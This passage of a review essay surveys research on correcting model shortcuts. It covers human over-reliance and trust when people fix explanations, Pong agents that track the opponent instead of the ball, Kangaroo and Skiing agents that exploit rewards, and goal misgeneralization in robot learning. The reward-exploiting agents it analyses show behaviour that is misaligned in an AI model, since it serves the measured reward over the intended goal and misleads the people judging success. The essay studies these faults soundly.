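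| Photographs shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted the group well were about as likely to be correct as descriptions overall. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two tools' groups.

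The likely reason is that the tools select errors. A group might consist of snowy photographs in which the network missed a train, and leave out many snowy photographs in which it found one. "It fails in snow" would fit every photograph in the group but be false. People also disagreed about what they saw. The three people who looked at each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' groups, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

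Newer tools mostly improve the grouping of errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses concepts to form groups and checks them against known types of error. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduced the checking needed to find groups of errors in judging toxic comments, using 2–10% of the available information about which errors belonged together. Both evaluations measure how well a tool recovers already defined groups, so they don't test whether a person would reach the right explanation for a new group.

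To find a shortcut, a tool that groups errors into slices also needs examples on which the shortcut fails. If every image in the available data has a tag that matches its label, the tag causes no errors to group. Even a correct description of where a model fails may not reveal the cause.

### How the diagnosis determines the repair

What people think caused an error affects what they do next. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 people who worked with machine learning, then surveyed 31 who had developed models. The survey showed participants a misclassified bird and a wrong credit decision. They could explore which training examples would matter most if removed, relabelled or given more weight, and then chose the view they found most useful.

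No repair was a clear favourite across the two tasks, with 39% of choices for more weight, 38% for removal and 23% for new labels. In their written answers, participants linked their choice to their hypothesis about the error. For example, those who thought the training images lacked variety often proposed collecting particular new images or creating altered copies. In the interviews, people had similarly associated removal with mislabelled or outdated data, and extra weight or new data with unusual cases.

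Participants also wanted to see several examples before deciding. In 64% of choices, they asked for ten training examples, the maximum, and nobody chose only one or two. Several said that seeing a group of examples helped them check their hypothesis.

The survey did not test whether the hypotheses were correct or the repairs worked, and its participants worked with an imaginary product. Still, it suggests how a wrong diagnosis could leave a shortcut in place. In the hospital tag example, a developer who blamed the errors on a lack of variety might collect more images from the same hospitals, where the tag would still usually match the label. A developer who blamed bad labels might remove the images in which the tag did not match the disease, making the shortcut more reliable in training.

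A repair can also help beyond the errors that prompted it. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a network that did badly on pictures of sitting white teddy bears. Further training on such pictures improved its accuracy on them and on overlapping groups of errors. The groups may have shared a cause, but extra training on any teddy bears could have produced the same improvement. To tell which, the researchers would need to compare training on sitting white bears with the same amount of training on other teddy bears.

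## Whether people accept wrong explanations and misjudge the corrected model

Even people who know what a good explanation looks like may accept a wrong explanation or change a right one when they correct a model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance when people make them with an AI's advice. After correcting the model, people may trust it too much because they have worked on it, or too little because they remember its mistakes. How often people accept wrong output seems to depend heavily on how easily they can check it.

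### Correcting boxes around blurred faces

Pesenti and colleagues tested the first risk in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide which boxes were wrong. In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were exactly right, eight overlapped the true position by a quarter, and eight missed it completely.

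Accuracy and agreement measure how much of the true box and the model's box, respectively, a participant's final box covered. The table gives averages for the first experiment and for the second session of the second experiment. The first and last rows follow from the number of boxes of each kind. "Wrong" includes boxes that were partly right.

| | First experiment, easy images | First experiment, hard images | Second experiment, easy images | Second experiment, hard images |
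|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if nobody moved a box | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of people's feedback | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Agreement with correct boxes | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes if everyone found the face exactly | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the first experiment, agreement with wrong boxes on easy images was near its minimum, so there was hardly any automation bias. Agreement was somewhat higher on hard images, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally satisfactory. Overall accuracy was 0.76 in the first experiment and 0.78 in the second, both better than leaving every box alone.

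The results on the hard images are less reassuring, because the average participant scored slightly worse than someone who pressed "Confirm" every time would have. Participants improved the wrong boxes but under-relied on the correct ones, moving them so that the final box covered only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the right area. This cancelled out the benefit of improving the wrong boxes.

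Some of these moves may have been small, because the instructions asked people to move any box that could be even slightly better placed. The researchers also picked the hard images because people in a pilot study did badly on them. But a misplaced box could matter if developers turned it into a training mask, because marking part of the face as irrelevant is the kind of mistake that did the most harm in the tests of R4.

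Pesenti and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the order of good and bad outputs affects people's judgement. In the first experiment, three groups saw the same images, but the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. On hard images, agreement with wrong boxes was 0.19 in the group that saw most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two. Seeing errors early therefore made people slightly more critical of the boxes, but the average rating of the model was about 3.1 out of 7 in every group.

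In the second experiment, people first worked with a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. After a five-second wait for a supposed update, everyone did the same second session, with a model that was right 60% of the time. The first model's accuracy had no effect on how often people agreed with the model in the second session, and average accuracy on wrong boxes varied only from 0.68 to 0.70 between groups. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when told that a model has been updated.

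### When checking takes more work

Nourani, Roy and colleagues found a stronger order effect in an earlier study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021). They asked students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students had 30 cooking videos and a search tool that used a real model to detect actions, objects and places. Four rules involved things the model detected well, and four involved things it detected badly. Some students started with the rules involving things it detected well, and others started with the rest.

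Among the 110 students analysed, those who started with the model's strengths gave significantly more wrong answers about the rules. Order accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in errors. Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra errors to automation bias, saying that good early results led people to rely on the tool too much. Students who started with the weaknesses underestimated how well the model detected the things it was good at.

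Explanations did not significantly reduce errors. When students predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who saw explanations were more confident in their predictions.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

- In the face task, everything needed to check the box was on the screen. In the kitchen task, students had to open videos and watch them, and to find something the tool had missed, they had to watch videos it had listed as not matching.
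- People in the face task responded to every output and could correct it. The students chose what to inspect and could correct nothing.
- Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement with wrong outputs directly. Nourani and colleagues measured wrong answers about the rules, so over-reliance is their interpretation. Students who started with the strengths also faced the model's weaknesses last, when they may have been tired.

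The most important difference is probably how much effort checking takes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when checking it takes less mental effort than doing the task themselves. Correcting a medical model may be more like the kitchen task than the face task, because a doctor can't tell at a glance whether a highlighted region affected the diagnosis.

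Outside these two studies, people have often followed wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, 66% of tutors' answers and 75.5% of crowd workers' answers were wrong when the AI's label was wrong. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors.

### Explanations that make errors look reasonable

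An explanation can also make an error seem more acceptable. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 165 people handwritten digits with a network's answers. In half the conditions, people also saw three training images that had led the network to its answer. For example, when the network read a 6 as a 0, they saw three zeros that looked like sixes. The control group saw three unrelated digits.

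People rated the correctness of each answer from 1 to 5. Wrong answers scored 1.82 with the explanatory examples and 1.62 without, while ratings of right answers hardly changed. A second experiment with 184 people found the same pattern (1.40 with examples and 1.24 without). The effect is small, and people still knew that the answers were wrong. They may have given higher ratings only because the mistakes seemed understandable. Ford and colleagues did not ask anyone to correct the network, so it is unclear whether such a small change in ratings would lead to fewer corrections. The examples had no effect on overall trust.

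Other research has found examples helpful. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a study in which people thought aloud while using an AI's advice. Graphs of feature importance anchored people, pulling their judgement towards the model's, but examples did not have this effect and prompted them to assess the prediction more carefully. Few people need to reason about whether a digit is a 6, so examples may help less in that task.

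In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested anchoring with a model that actually learned from people's answers. Their 36 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The study used active learning, in which the model selects the cases it is least certain about for people to label. Anchoring on the model's answers is especially risky here because they are least reliable in these cases.

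Twelve people saw only the case, another twelve saw the case and the model's prediction, and a third twelve saw the case, the prediction and a chart of the five most influential features. The model retrained after each answer. Each person labelled 20 cases for a new model and 20 for a more mature one.

| | Case only | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
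| Agreement with the mature model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct labels, new model | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct labels, mature model | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

With twelve people per group, these averages are only suggestive. The effect of explanations depended more clearly on how well people had done in 20 practice cases. Better performers labeled more accurately with explanations than with the prediction alone, while weaker performers became less accurate and more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. This anchoring had no statistically significant effect on the newly trained models, which gained 12 to 14 percentage points of accuracy in all three groups.

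Ghai and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations. Ratings were lower when the model's prediction was wrong. But among the predictions people accepted, the ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That is a problem for methods such as CAIPI, which depend on people objecting to the explanation of an answer they accept.

People may also repeat what the model shows them when they correct it, as in the product-review experiment described earlier. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) had people read emails about hockey and baseball, and asked some of them to name the three most useful words for classifying each email. An accurate classifier already relied on 52% of the words chosen by people who had seen its words highlighted, and 40% of those chosen by people who had not. With a weaker classifier, the figures were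 28% and 21%.

The copying did no measurable harm. When the researchers later applied the feedback, the classifiers improved by about the same amount whether or not people had seen explanations. However, the test emails came from the same collection as the training emails, so the study did not test how the classifiers would perform on emails from a different source.

### Trust after correcting a model

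The second risk is that people misjudge the model after correcting it. In a 2020 study, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that people who corrected boxes around faces trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it was improving. Their 2026 paper extends that experiment and adds two experiments on text.

In the image experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures. The simulated system was right 80% of the time in every round. Some people only judged whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, but it didn't.

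The paper's abstract reports that correcting boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. Trust did not differ significantly, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance (p = 0.050). People who corrected boxes did have a significantly more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because fixing an error takes time and makes the error easier to remember. The data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

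People in all four groups thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Telling them that it was learning made no significant difference.

In the two text experiments, by contrast, correcting the words in an explanation did not lower trust or perceived accuracy. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also changed the list of words. The first experiment had 144 crowd workers, and the second had 94 people from a computer science department.

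People thought the classifier was improving although it never changed. This happened in both experiments, even in the group that gave no feedback, whom the researchers had told only that their responses would go to human reviewers. Correcting the classifier therefore can't have caused the impression of improvement. The order of the passages can't explain it either, because the impression persisted when the second text experiment varied the order.

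Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually adjusted their thinking to match the classifier's. Participants in the second text experiment also rated its words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. If people did change their thinking this way, that is worrying for explanation-guided correction, where the model is supposed to adjust to the person. The researchers had planted a fault in the classifier by making it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history, but the paper does not report whether people noticed those words. Participants may instead have become better at following the classifier's reasoning and mistaken that for better performance.

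The researchers attribute the difference between images and text to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting the box means fixing an obvious mistake. Which five words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the system one's own preferences. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different materials and none varied subjectivity alone. Honeycutt and colleagues also point out that a box around a face is more a part of the answer than an explanation of it. The same objection applies to the boxes Pesenti and colleagues used.

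Explanations can help people match their trust to a model's accuracy. In the income study by Ghai and colleagues, the mature models were about 80% accurate and the new ones about 64%. People who saw explanations trusted the mature model more, giving it an average rating of 2.99 out of 5, compared with 2.42 for the new model. People who saw only predictions did not adjust their trust this way.

### Expecting a model to correct itself

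Smith-Renner and colleagues examined what happens when people see explanations but have no way to respond. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one using a classifier that was 76.5% accurate and the other using one that was 94.4% accurate. Only some participants saw highlighted words. Within each group, some people could not give feedback, some could correct the labels, and some could name important words.

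With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effects, so explanations without feedback were the worst combination. The drop in trust was reasonable because the explanations mostly showed people how poor the classifier's reasons were. It is harder to say whether the higher trust among people who gave feedback was justified, because the classifier had not yet used their feedback.

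With the better classifier, frustration was low in every group. People who had to name important words without seeing which words the classifier relied on trusted it less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

Participants also had to predict how the weaker classifier would now label an email that it had previously got wrong. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected it to label the email correctly, compared with 53% of those who had given none. Some people assumed that any such program learns through use. One participant, who had given no feedback to the better classifier, wrote that "these sorts of things just get better at what they do".

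The researchers applied the feedback after the study to see how much it would really have helped:

| | Weaker classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After people's labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After people's important words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

With both classifiers, people who gave word feedback expected more improvement than people who gave none. This was reasonable for the weaker classifier, but the better one had little room to improve, which people had no way of knowing. Someone who expects a fault to disappear by itself has less reason to report it again, and someone who has already reported it may assume it is gone.

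None of these experiments shows how people would judge a model whose shortcut they had actually corrected. Pesenti et al. and Honeycutt et al. used systems that never learned from the feedback. Smith-Renner et al. applied the feedback only after participants had finished. The income model did learn, but only from labels, and its test data came from the same census survey as its training data.

Keeping the model fixed made sense for studying perception, because people might otherwise have liked the system better simply because it had improved. But it leaves out the case that matters most for a symptom patch, where people see the explanations improve while the model keeps using the shortcut. In the text experiments, people thought they saw progress when neither the model nor its explanations had changed, so they would presumably be even easier to convince if the explanations did improve.

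### Remedies for over-reliance

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Most recent tests concern the first kind, and they measure people's decisions rather than their corrections to explanations.

A common suggestion is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. At that rate, someone who switches half the time at a confidence of 2 would switch about a quarter of the time at a confidence of 4.

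An initial answer therefore seems to give people something to weigh against the AI's advice. But the analysis does not compare people who answered first with people who saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show that answering first reduces over-reliance. People can also be confident in a wrong initial answer, which makes them more likely to keep it.

Some direct evidence supports having people make their own prediction before they see the model's output. The 2024 paper on decision support describes an earlier study in which people relied too much on a model's stated confidence when they saw it on its own, but not when they saw it after making their own prediction. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice still shifted people's judgements towards it in a pathology task after they had made their own estimates, and that the shift was larger under time pressure. Predicting first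 therefore probably helps less when people are in a hurry, which is when hospital staff would most need that help.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which uses prompts to make people think before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people looking for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. A prompt about the plan's assumptions led to significantly more accurate feedback than a what-if prompt. Neither prompt alone nor both together was significantly better than no prompt.

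Designers can also hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers. The other gave them smaller parts of the problem to solve, without the AI's answers.

Showing people the two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who solved the smaller parts without seeing the answers did not show this imbalance, but mainly because they lost useful advice and did worse where the AI was right. On those questions they scored 25.1 points below people who saw the two answers, and about 8 points below people with no help. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two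 methods.

In explanation-guided correction, people could commit first by marking the regions that should matter before they see the saliency map. A radiologist who had marked the lung and then saw the hospital tag highlighted would have a specific disagreement to resolve, even if the model's diagnosis was right. None of these studies tried this. Marking every image would also take time, and a tired radiologist might just copy the mark from the previous image.

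These remedies don't address the belief that a model has improved when it hasn't. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling users what will happen to their feedback and how accurate the model could become. That may not be enough, because people in the text experiments perceived improvement even when nobody had told them to expect an update. Developers could instead show users the model's results on a fixed set of cases before and after each update. Those cases could reveal a shortcut only if they served as a shift test.

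## A Pong agent and robots that learned the wrong goal

Shift tests are easier to run on a video game agent than on a medical model, because an experimenter can hide one object or change one rule and let the agent keep playing. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used such a test in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* to show that agents that seemed to have mastered Pong were relying on the wrong object. The researchers then corrected the fault by deleting that object from the agents' inputs.

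### Watching the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, the agent and the game's own program each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent's final score is its points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. Standard agents, neural networks that see only the screen, won by 16.4 points on average. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing, the same agents did no better than random play, which loses ordinary Pong by about 20.7 points.

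The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the paddle and the ball was 0.996, so an agent that tracks the opponent's paddle hardly needs to track the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may be why the agents came to rely on the paddle.

Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player, so a person reviewing them would have had nothing to object to. The maps may even have been accurate, since a network can respond to all three objects and still infer the ball's height mainly from the opponent's paddle.

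### From objects to relations to moves

Delfosse and colleagues found the cause with agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). These extend the concept bottleneck models that doctors and blackjack players worked with, by adding a step for relations between objects:

screen *s* → objects Ω → relations Γ → move *a*

1. An object detector lists each object with its position, previous position, size, colour and orientation. In the experiments, a program read these from the game's memory, so the agents never misperceived an object.
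2. A fixed set of functions turns the objects into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks a move from the relations. The researchers first train a small neural network to do this by reinforcement learning, then convert it into a decision tree that a person can read.

Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 80, the ball is at 100 and the opponent's paddle is at 98. One tree moves the agent's paddle up if the ball is more than 5 units above it, and another moves it up if the opponent's paddle is more than 5 units above it. Both trees move the paddle up here, and they will agree almost all the time in ordinary Pong. But if the opponent's paddle stays at 40 while the ball is at 100, the first tree still moves the agent's paddle up, while the second moves it down and misses the ball.

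The tree from the real agent chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This led the researchers to look at how the opponent moved and then hide the opponent. The saliency maps had shown which objects mattered, but the tree also showed which relation between them the agent used.

### Deleting the opponent

An expert can intervene at any point in this chain by deleting an object, a property such as colour, a relation everywhere it occurs, or a relation for one pair of objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers then train an agent on the shortened list.

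For Pong, they deleted the opponent, which removed every relation that included it. This was safer than deleting only the distance between the paddles, because the agent could have inferred the ball's height equally well from the opponent's position.

The researchers acted as the experts themselves. They read the trees, chose what to delete and wrote the extra rewards described below. The results therefore show what a correction can do when the people making it know both the game and the method, but not whether anyone else would have noticed the fault.

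| | Standard agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Pong, opponent hidden | Random level | Random level | Still plays well |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

In ordinary Pong, the three types of agent score less than two points apart, which is within the variation between runs. As with the hospital tag, nobody could have identified the faulty agent from the ordinary score.

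The guided agent's success with the opponent hidden is weaker evidence than it seems, because that agent never receives the opponent's position and so hiding the opponent doesn't change its inputs. The test confirms that an agent can play well without the cue, but any agent that had learned to play from the shortened list of inputs would have passed.

Deleting the opponent worked partly because Pong has so few objects. With the opponent gone, the agent could locate the ball only by tracking the ball itself, so it had no other shortcut to switch to.

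Deletion can also remove useful information. A good Pong player might look at the opponent to aim where it isn't. The guided agent couldn't do this and showed no measurable loss, but it faced a simple opponent that always follows the ball. In Boxing, guided SCoBots scored 69.0 and unguided ones 97.1, so an expert's choices can make an agent worse.

The researchers also tried a correction that left the opponent in view. They added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, mainly because an untrained agent rarely scores and so has little to learn from. The reward cut the average wait for a winning shot from about 2,230 steps to 820. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

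*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents another way to build an editable agent. Its method, INTERPRETER, trains a decision tree to imitate a finished neural network, then converts the tree into a Python program that an expert can edit. Each test in the program uses either one measurement or the difference between two, such as a player's current position minus its previous one. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games.

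A program that imitates a faulty network will usually copy the fault. An expert who deletes a line about the opponent also has to write the line about the ball that should replace it. Retraining after a deletion, as with SCoBots, lets the agent find the replacement itself, but the expert has less control over what it finds.

### Rewards that lead somewhere else

In Kangaroo, unlike in CoinRun, the reward was at fault. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching the monkeys that attack her earns more points than climbing. Agents therefore learned what the points rewarded, and tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

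Deleting the monkeys from the agent's inputs would not have changed how the game awarded points, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress along the route. It rewards the agent for moving up on any floor and for moving sideways in a direction that alternates by floor, starting with right on the lowest. Moving 4 pixels in the correct sideways direction earns 4, and climbing 10 pixels earns 2. Pacing back and forth earns nothing overall because each step back cancels a step forward.

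Guided SCoBots completed the level far more often than unguided ones, and the standard agents did not complete it. The score alone could have given the opposite impression. The standard agents scored only 790 points in this comparison but 13,297 with an older version of the game software, over four times the human score of 3,035.

In the game Skiing, a reward added as a correction created a new fault. The player has to ski downhill between pairs of flags, and the game counts the flags only at the end, so an agent can't easily tell which moves earned the points. The researchers added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and the guided agents came close to the human score of −4,336.

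They caught this fault because a skier standing still is easy to notice. If the agent had found a less obvious way to collect the extra reward, they might have mistaken the higher return for success.

### Agents that fail when the game gets easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested how common such faults are in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They changed values in the memory of more than 30 Atari games to create over 220 variations, most of them easier than the original. An agent that does badly in a harder game may lack the skill, but if it does badly in an easier one, it probably depended on something that changed.

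In one variation of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stays still until the agent hits it back. One variation of Kangaroo has no monkeys or coconuts, so the way to the joey is safe. The table shows typical scores for six kinds of agent that learn from the screen, none of which had trained on the variations.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, opponent stays still | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no danger |
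|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 14,269 | 15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 13,588 | 81 |

Keeping the opponent still tests the Pong shortcut better than hiding it. Hiding the paddle gives the agent a screen unlike any it trained on, which could confuse it for other reasons. A still paddle looks normal but no longer follows the ball. Against a still opponent, five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA lost only three points, so learning from the screen doesn't always lead to this shortcut. The opponent's position can't mislead a guided SCoBot, although a still opponent might change how the rallies go.

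Some of the fall in Kangaroo scores was unavoidable, because the agents could no longer earn points by punching monkeys. But they could still earn points by rescuing the joey and collecting fruit, and they earned almost none. This supports the view that they had never learned to climb.

To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people and gave each one game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, people played the original and then the variation. On average, they did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games, including Pong and Kangaroo. Beginners have more room to improve than an agent that already wins by 19 points, so comparing the size of the changes is a little unfair to the agents, but that doesn't explain why the agents got worse.

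Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts, but a lower score can have other causes. In Breakout, a PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. The agent may have learned the right goal but failed to recognise a red ball. That failure is just as serious for anyone using the agent, but it would need a different correction.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the agents tested, about 20%. Agents that receive a list of objects coped well with changes of colour, but many changes to a game's rules still hurt their performance. Having named objects and relations therefore does not by itself prevent shortcuts.

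### The robot and the glass mug

With SCoBots, an expert reads the agent's decision process and looks for something wrong. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, start from a failure and ask an ordinary user about it. Andi Peng describes the usual situation with robots in MIT EECS's article *A faster way to teach a robot*: "when they fail, we don't really know why".

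Their example is a robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory that had only ceramic and metal ones. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes. The owner can't tell whether the cause was the glass, the table or the mug's location. The method has three phases.

**Diagnosis.** The user demonstrates the right behaviour once. The system then edits the scene, runs the robot's policy in each edited version, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the user did. Formally, it chooses the edit Δφ that minimises

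Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Φ(s₀′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢⱼ]

subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step *t*

- s₀′ is the scene in which the robot failed, and s₀ᶜᶠ is the edited scene.
- Φ turns a scene into a list of properties, where *i* numbers the objects and *j* the properties of each, such as material or colour.
- 1[…] is 1 if the property differs between the two scenes and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the changes.
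- aₜʰ is what the user did at step *t*, and aₜᶜᶠ is what the robot does in the edited scene.
- ε is how far the two may differ.

With invented numbers, suppose the user moves the arm 10, 10 and 4 centimetres in three steps, and ε is 1.

| Edit | Properties changed | Robot's movements | Close enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10, 17, 9 | No |
| Different table colour | 1 | 10, 16, 9 | No |
| Ceramic mug instead of glass | 1 | 10.3, 9.8, 4.2 | Yes |
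| Ceramic mug and different table colour | 2 | 10.1, 10, 4.1 | Yes |

The system picks the ceramic mug alone. Changing the table as well gives a slightly closer match, but it takes one more edit.

The user sees the robot fail with the glass mug and succeed with the ceramic one. The system then asks for feedback on whether the material should matter. A user who wants the robot to handle all mugs alike says no. Another user might think of the glass object as a cup, in which case the material does matter and the robot should not learn to ignore it.

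**Adaptation.** If the material shouldn't matter, the system makes a copy of the demonstration for each material on its list, keeps the user's movements the same, and trains the policy further on all the copies. CAIPI took the same approach with grey squares on pictures of clothing, but its copies kept a label instead of a sequence of movements.

Even if an edit restores the right behaviour, the feature it changed may not be the only cause of the failure. A darker table might also have helped, for example by making the glass easier to see. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that several edits may work, which is one reason they ask the user to check the result.

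### What users could tell

The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings. In the first, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In the second, it used a key to open a door on the way to the goal. In the third, a robot arm put one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours.

In a pilot study with the robot arm, five people tried without help to name the properties that mattered to a task, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many properties because they weren't sure what would affect the robot, and three listed too few. For instance, when asked about putting an object on a blue pan, they named the colour but forgot that the target could have been something other than a pan.

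The main study had 20 participants, only a tenth of whom had worked with machine learning. Each did 12 tasks, for 240 responses. They saw the agent fail and said which property, if any, had caused the failure. They identified the cause significantly more often when they had the edited version to compare, in all three settings (p < 0.001 in each). The benefit was largest with the robot arm, which had by far the most properties.

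This is good evidence that the comparison communicates what the system found, but weaker evidence that people can diagnose a robot, because the system had already done the search and its two versions usually differed in just one property. The paper calls the study a comparison between groups, but describes showing people the edited version after they had answered without it. If the same people answered twice, a second look could account for part of the improvement.

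Participants were also fairly good at judging whether a property should matter. When the task was to go to the blue object, for example, they correctly rejected a red one as a substitute 79% of the time. The other 21% of answers would have led the system to make the agent ignore a property the task depended on. Such an error does more damage than a wrong diagnosis because the system repeats it in every copy of the demonstration.

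Peng and colleagues report that with more accurate feedback, the agent needed fewer demonstrations from the user during further training. They compared copies that varied properties at random with copies based on people's diagnoses and on perfect diagnoses. To represent people's diagnoses, they varied the correct property as often as people had identified it and a random property otherwise, rather than using each person's actual answers. A program also supplied the demonstrations, so the saving in people's time is an estimate, and nobody has yet measured it with users who do the whole job.

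### Removing a cue and correcting a goal

Deleting the opponent prevents the Pong agent from wrongly relying on it. Varying the mug's material teaches the robot to act the same way whatever the material. Neither correction shows that the agent has learned the intended goal, because each is compatible with many wrong goals.

In the robot study's simplest setting, the agent always started in the top left corner during training, and the goal was always in the bottom right. If the agent failed when the goal changed from red to blue, and the user said that colour shouldn't matter, the system would make copies with the goal in every colour, still in the bottom right. An agent could do perfectly on these by ignoring the goal and heading for the corner, as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level. The tests after further training used changed objects and added distractors, so they would not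 have revealed this.

The researchers included failures caused by a moved goal, but the system could not edit location. For these failures, the user's correct response was that none of the listed properties was the cause. That answer is useful because it avoids a false correction, but it leaves the method with nothing to vary.

The Kangaroo correction has a similar gap. The added reward depends on the mother's floor and movements but not on the joey's position. In the ordinary game, following the route leads to the joey, so level completions don't show whether the agent has learned to reach the joey or just to zigzag upwards. Moving the joey to a lower floor would show which it has learned.

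The Pong agents also may not have had a wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment, but goal misgeneralization requires an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently. An agent that fails to return the ball when the opponent disappears may still be trying to return it but be unable to locate it without the opponent. An agent whose goal was to stay level with the opponent would stop beside a paddle that stopped moving. The scores don't show which goal the agents had, though a recording of the games might.

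If the agent only located the ball badly, deleting the unreliable cue fixes the cause. But if it had learned to value being level with something, it might now value being level with the ball, which wins at Pong but would be wrong in a game where the player has to dodge the ball.

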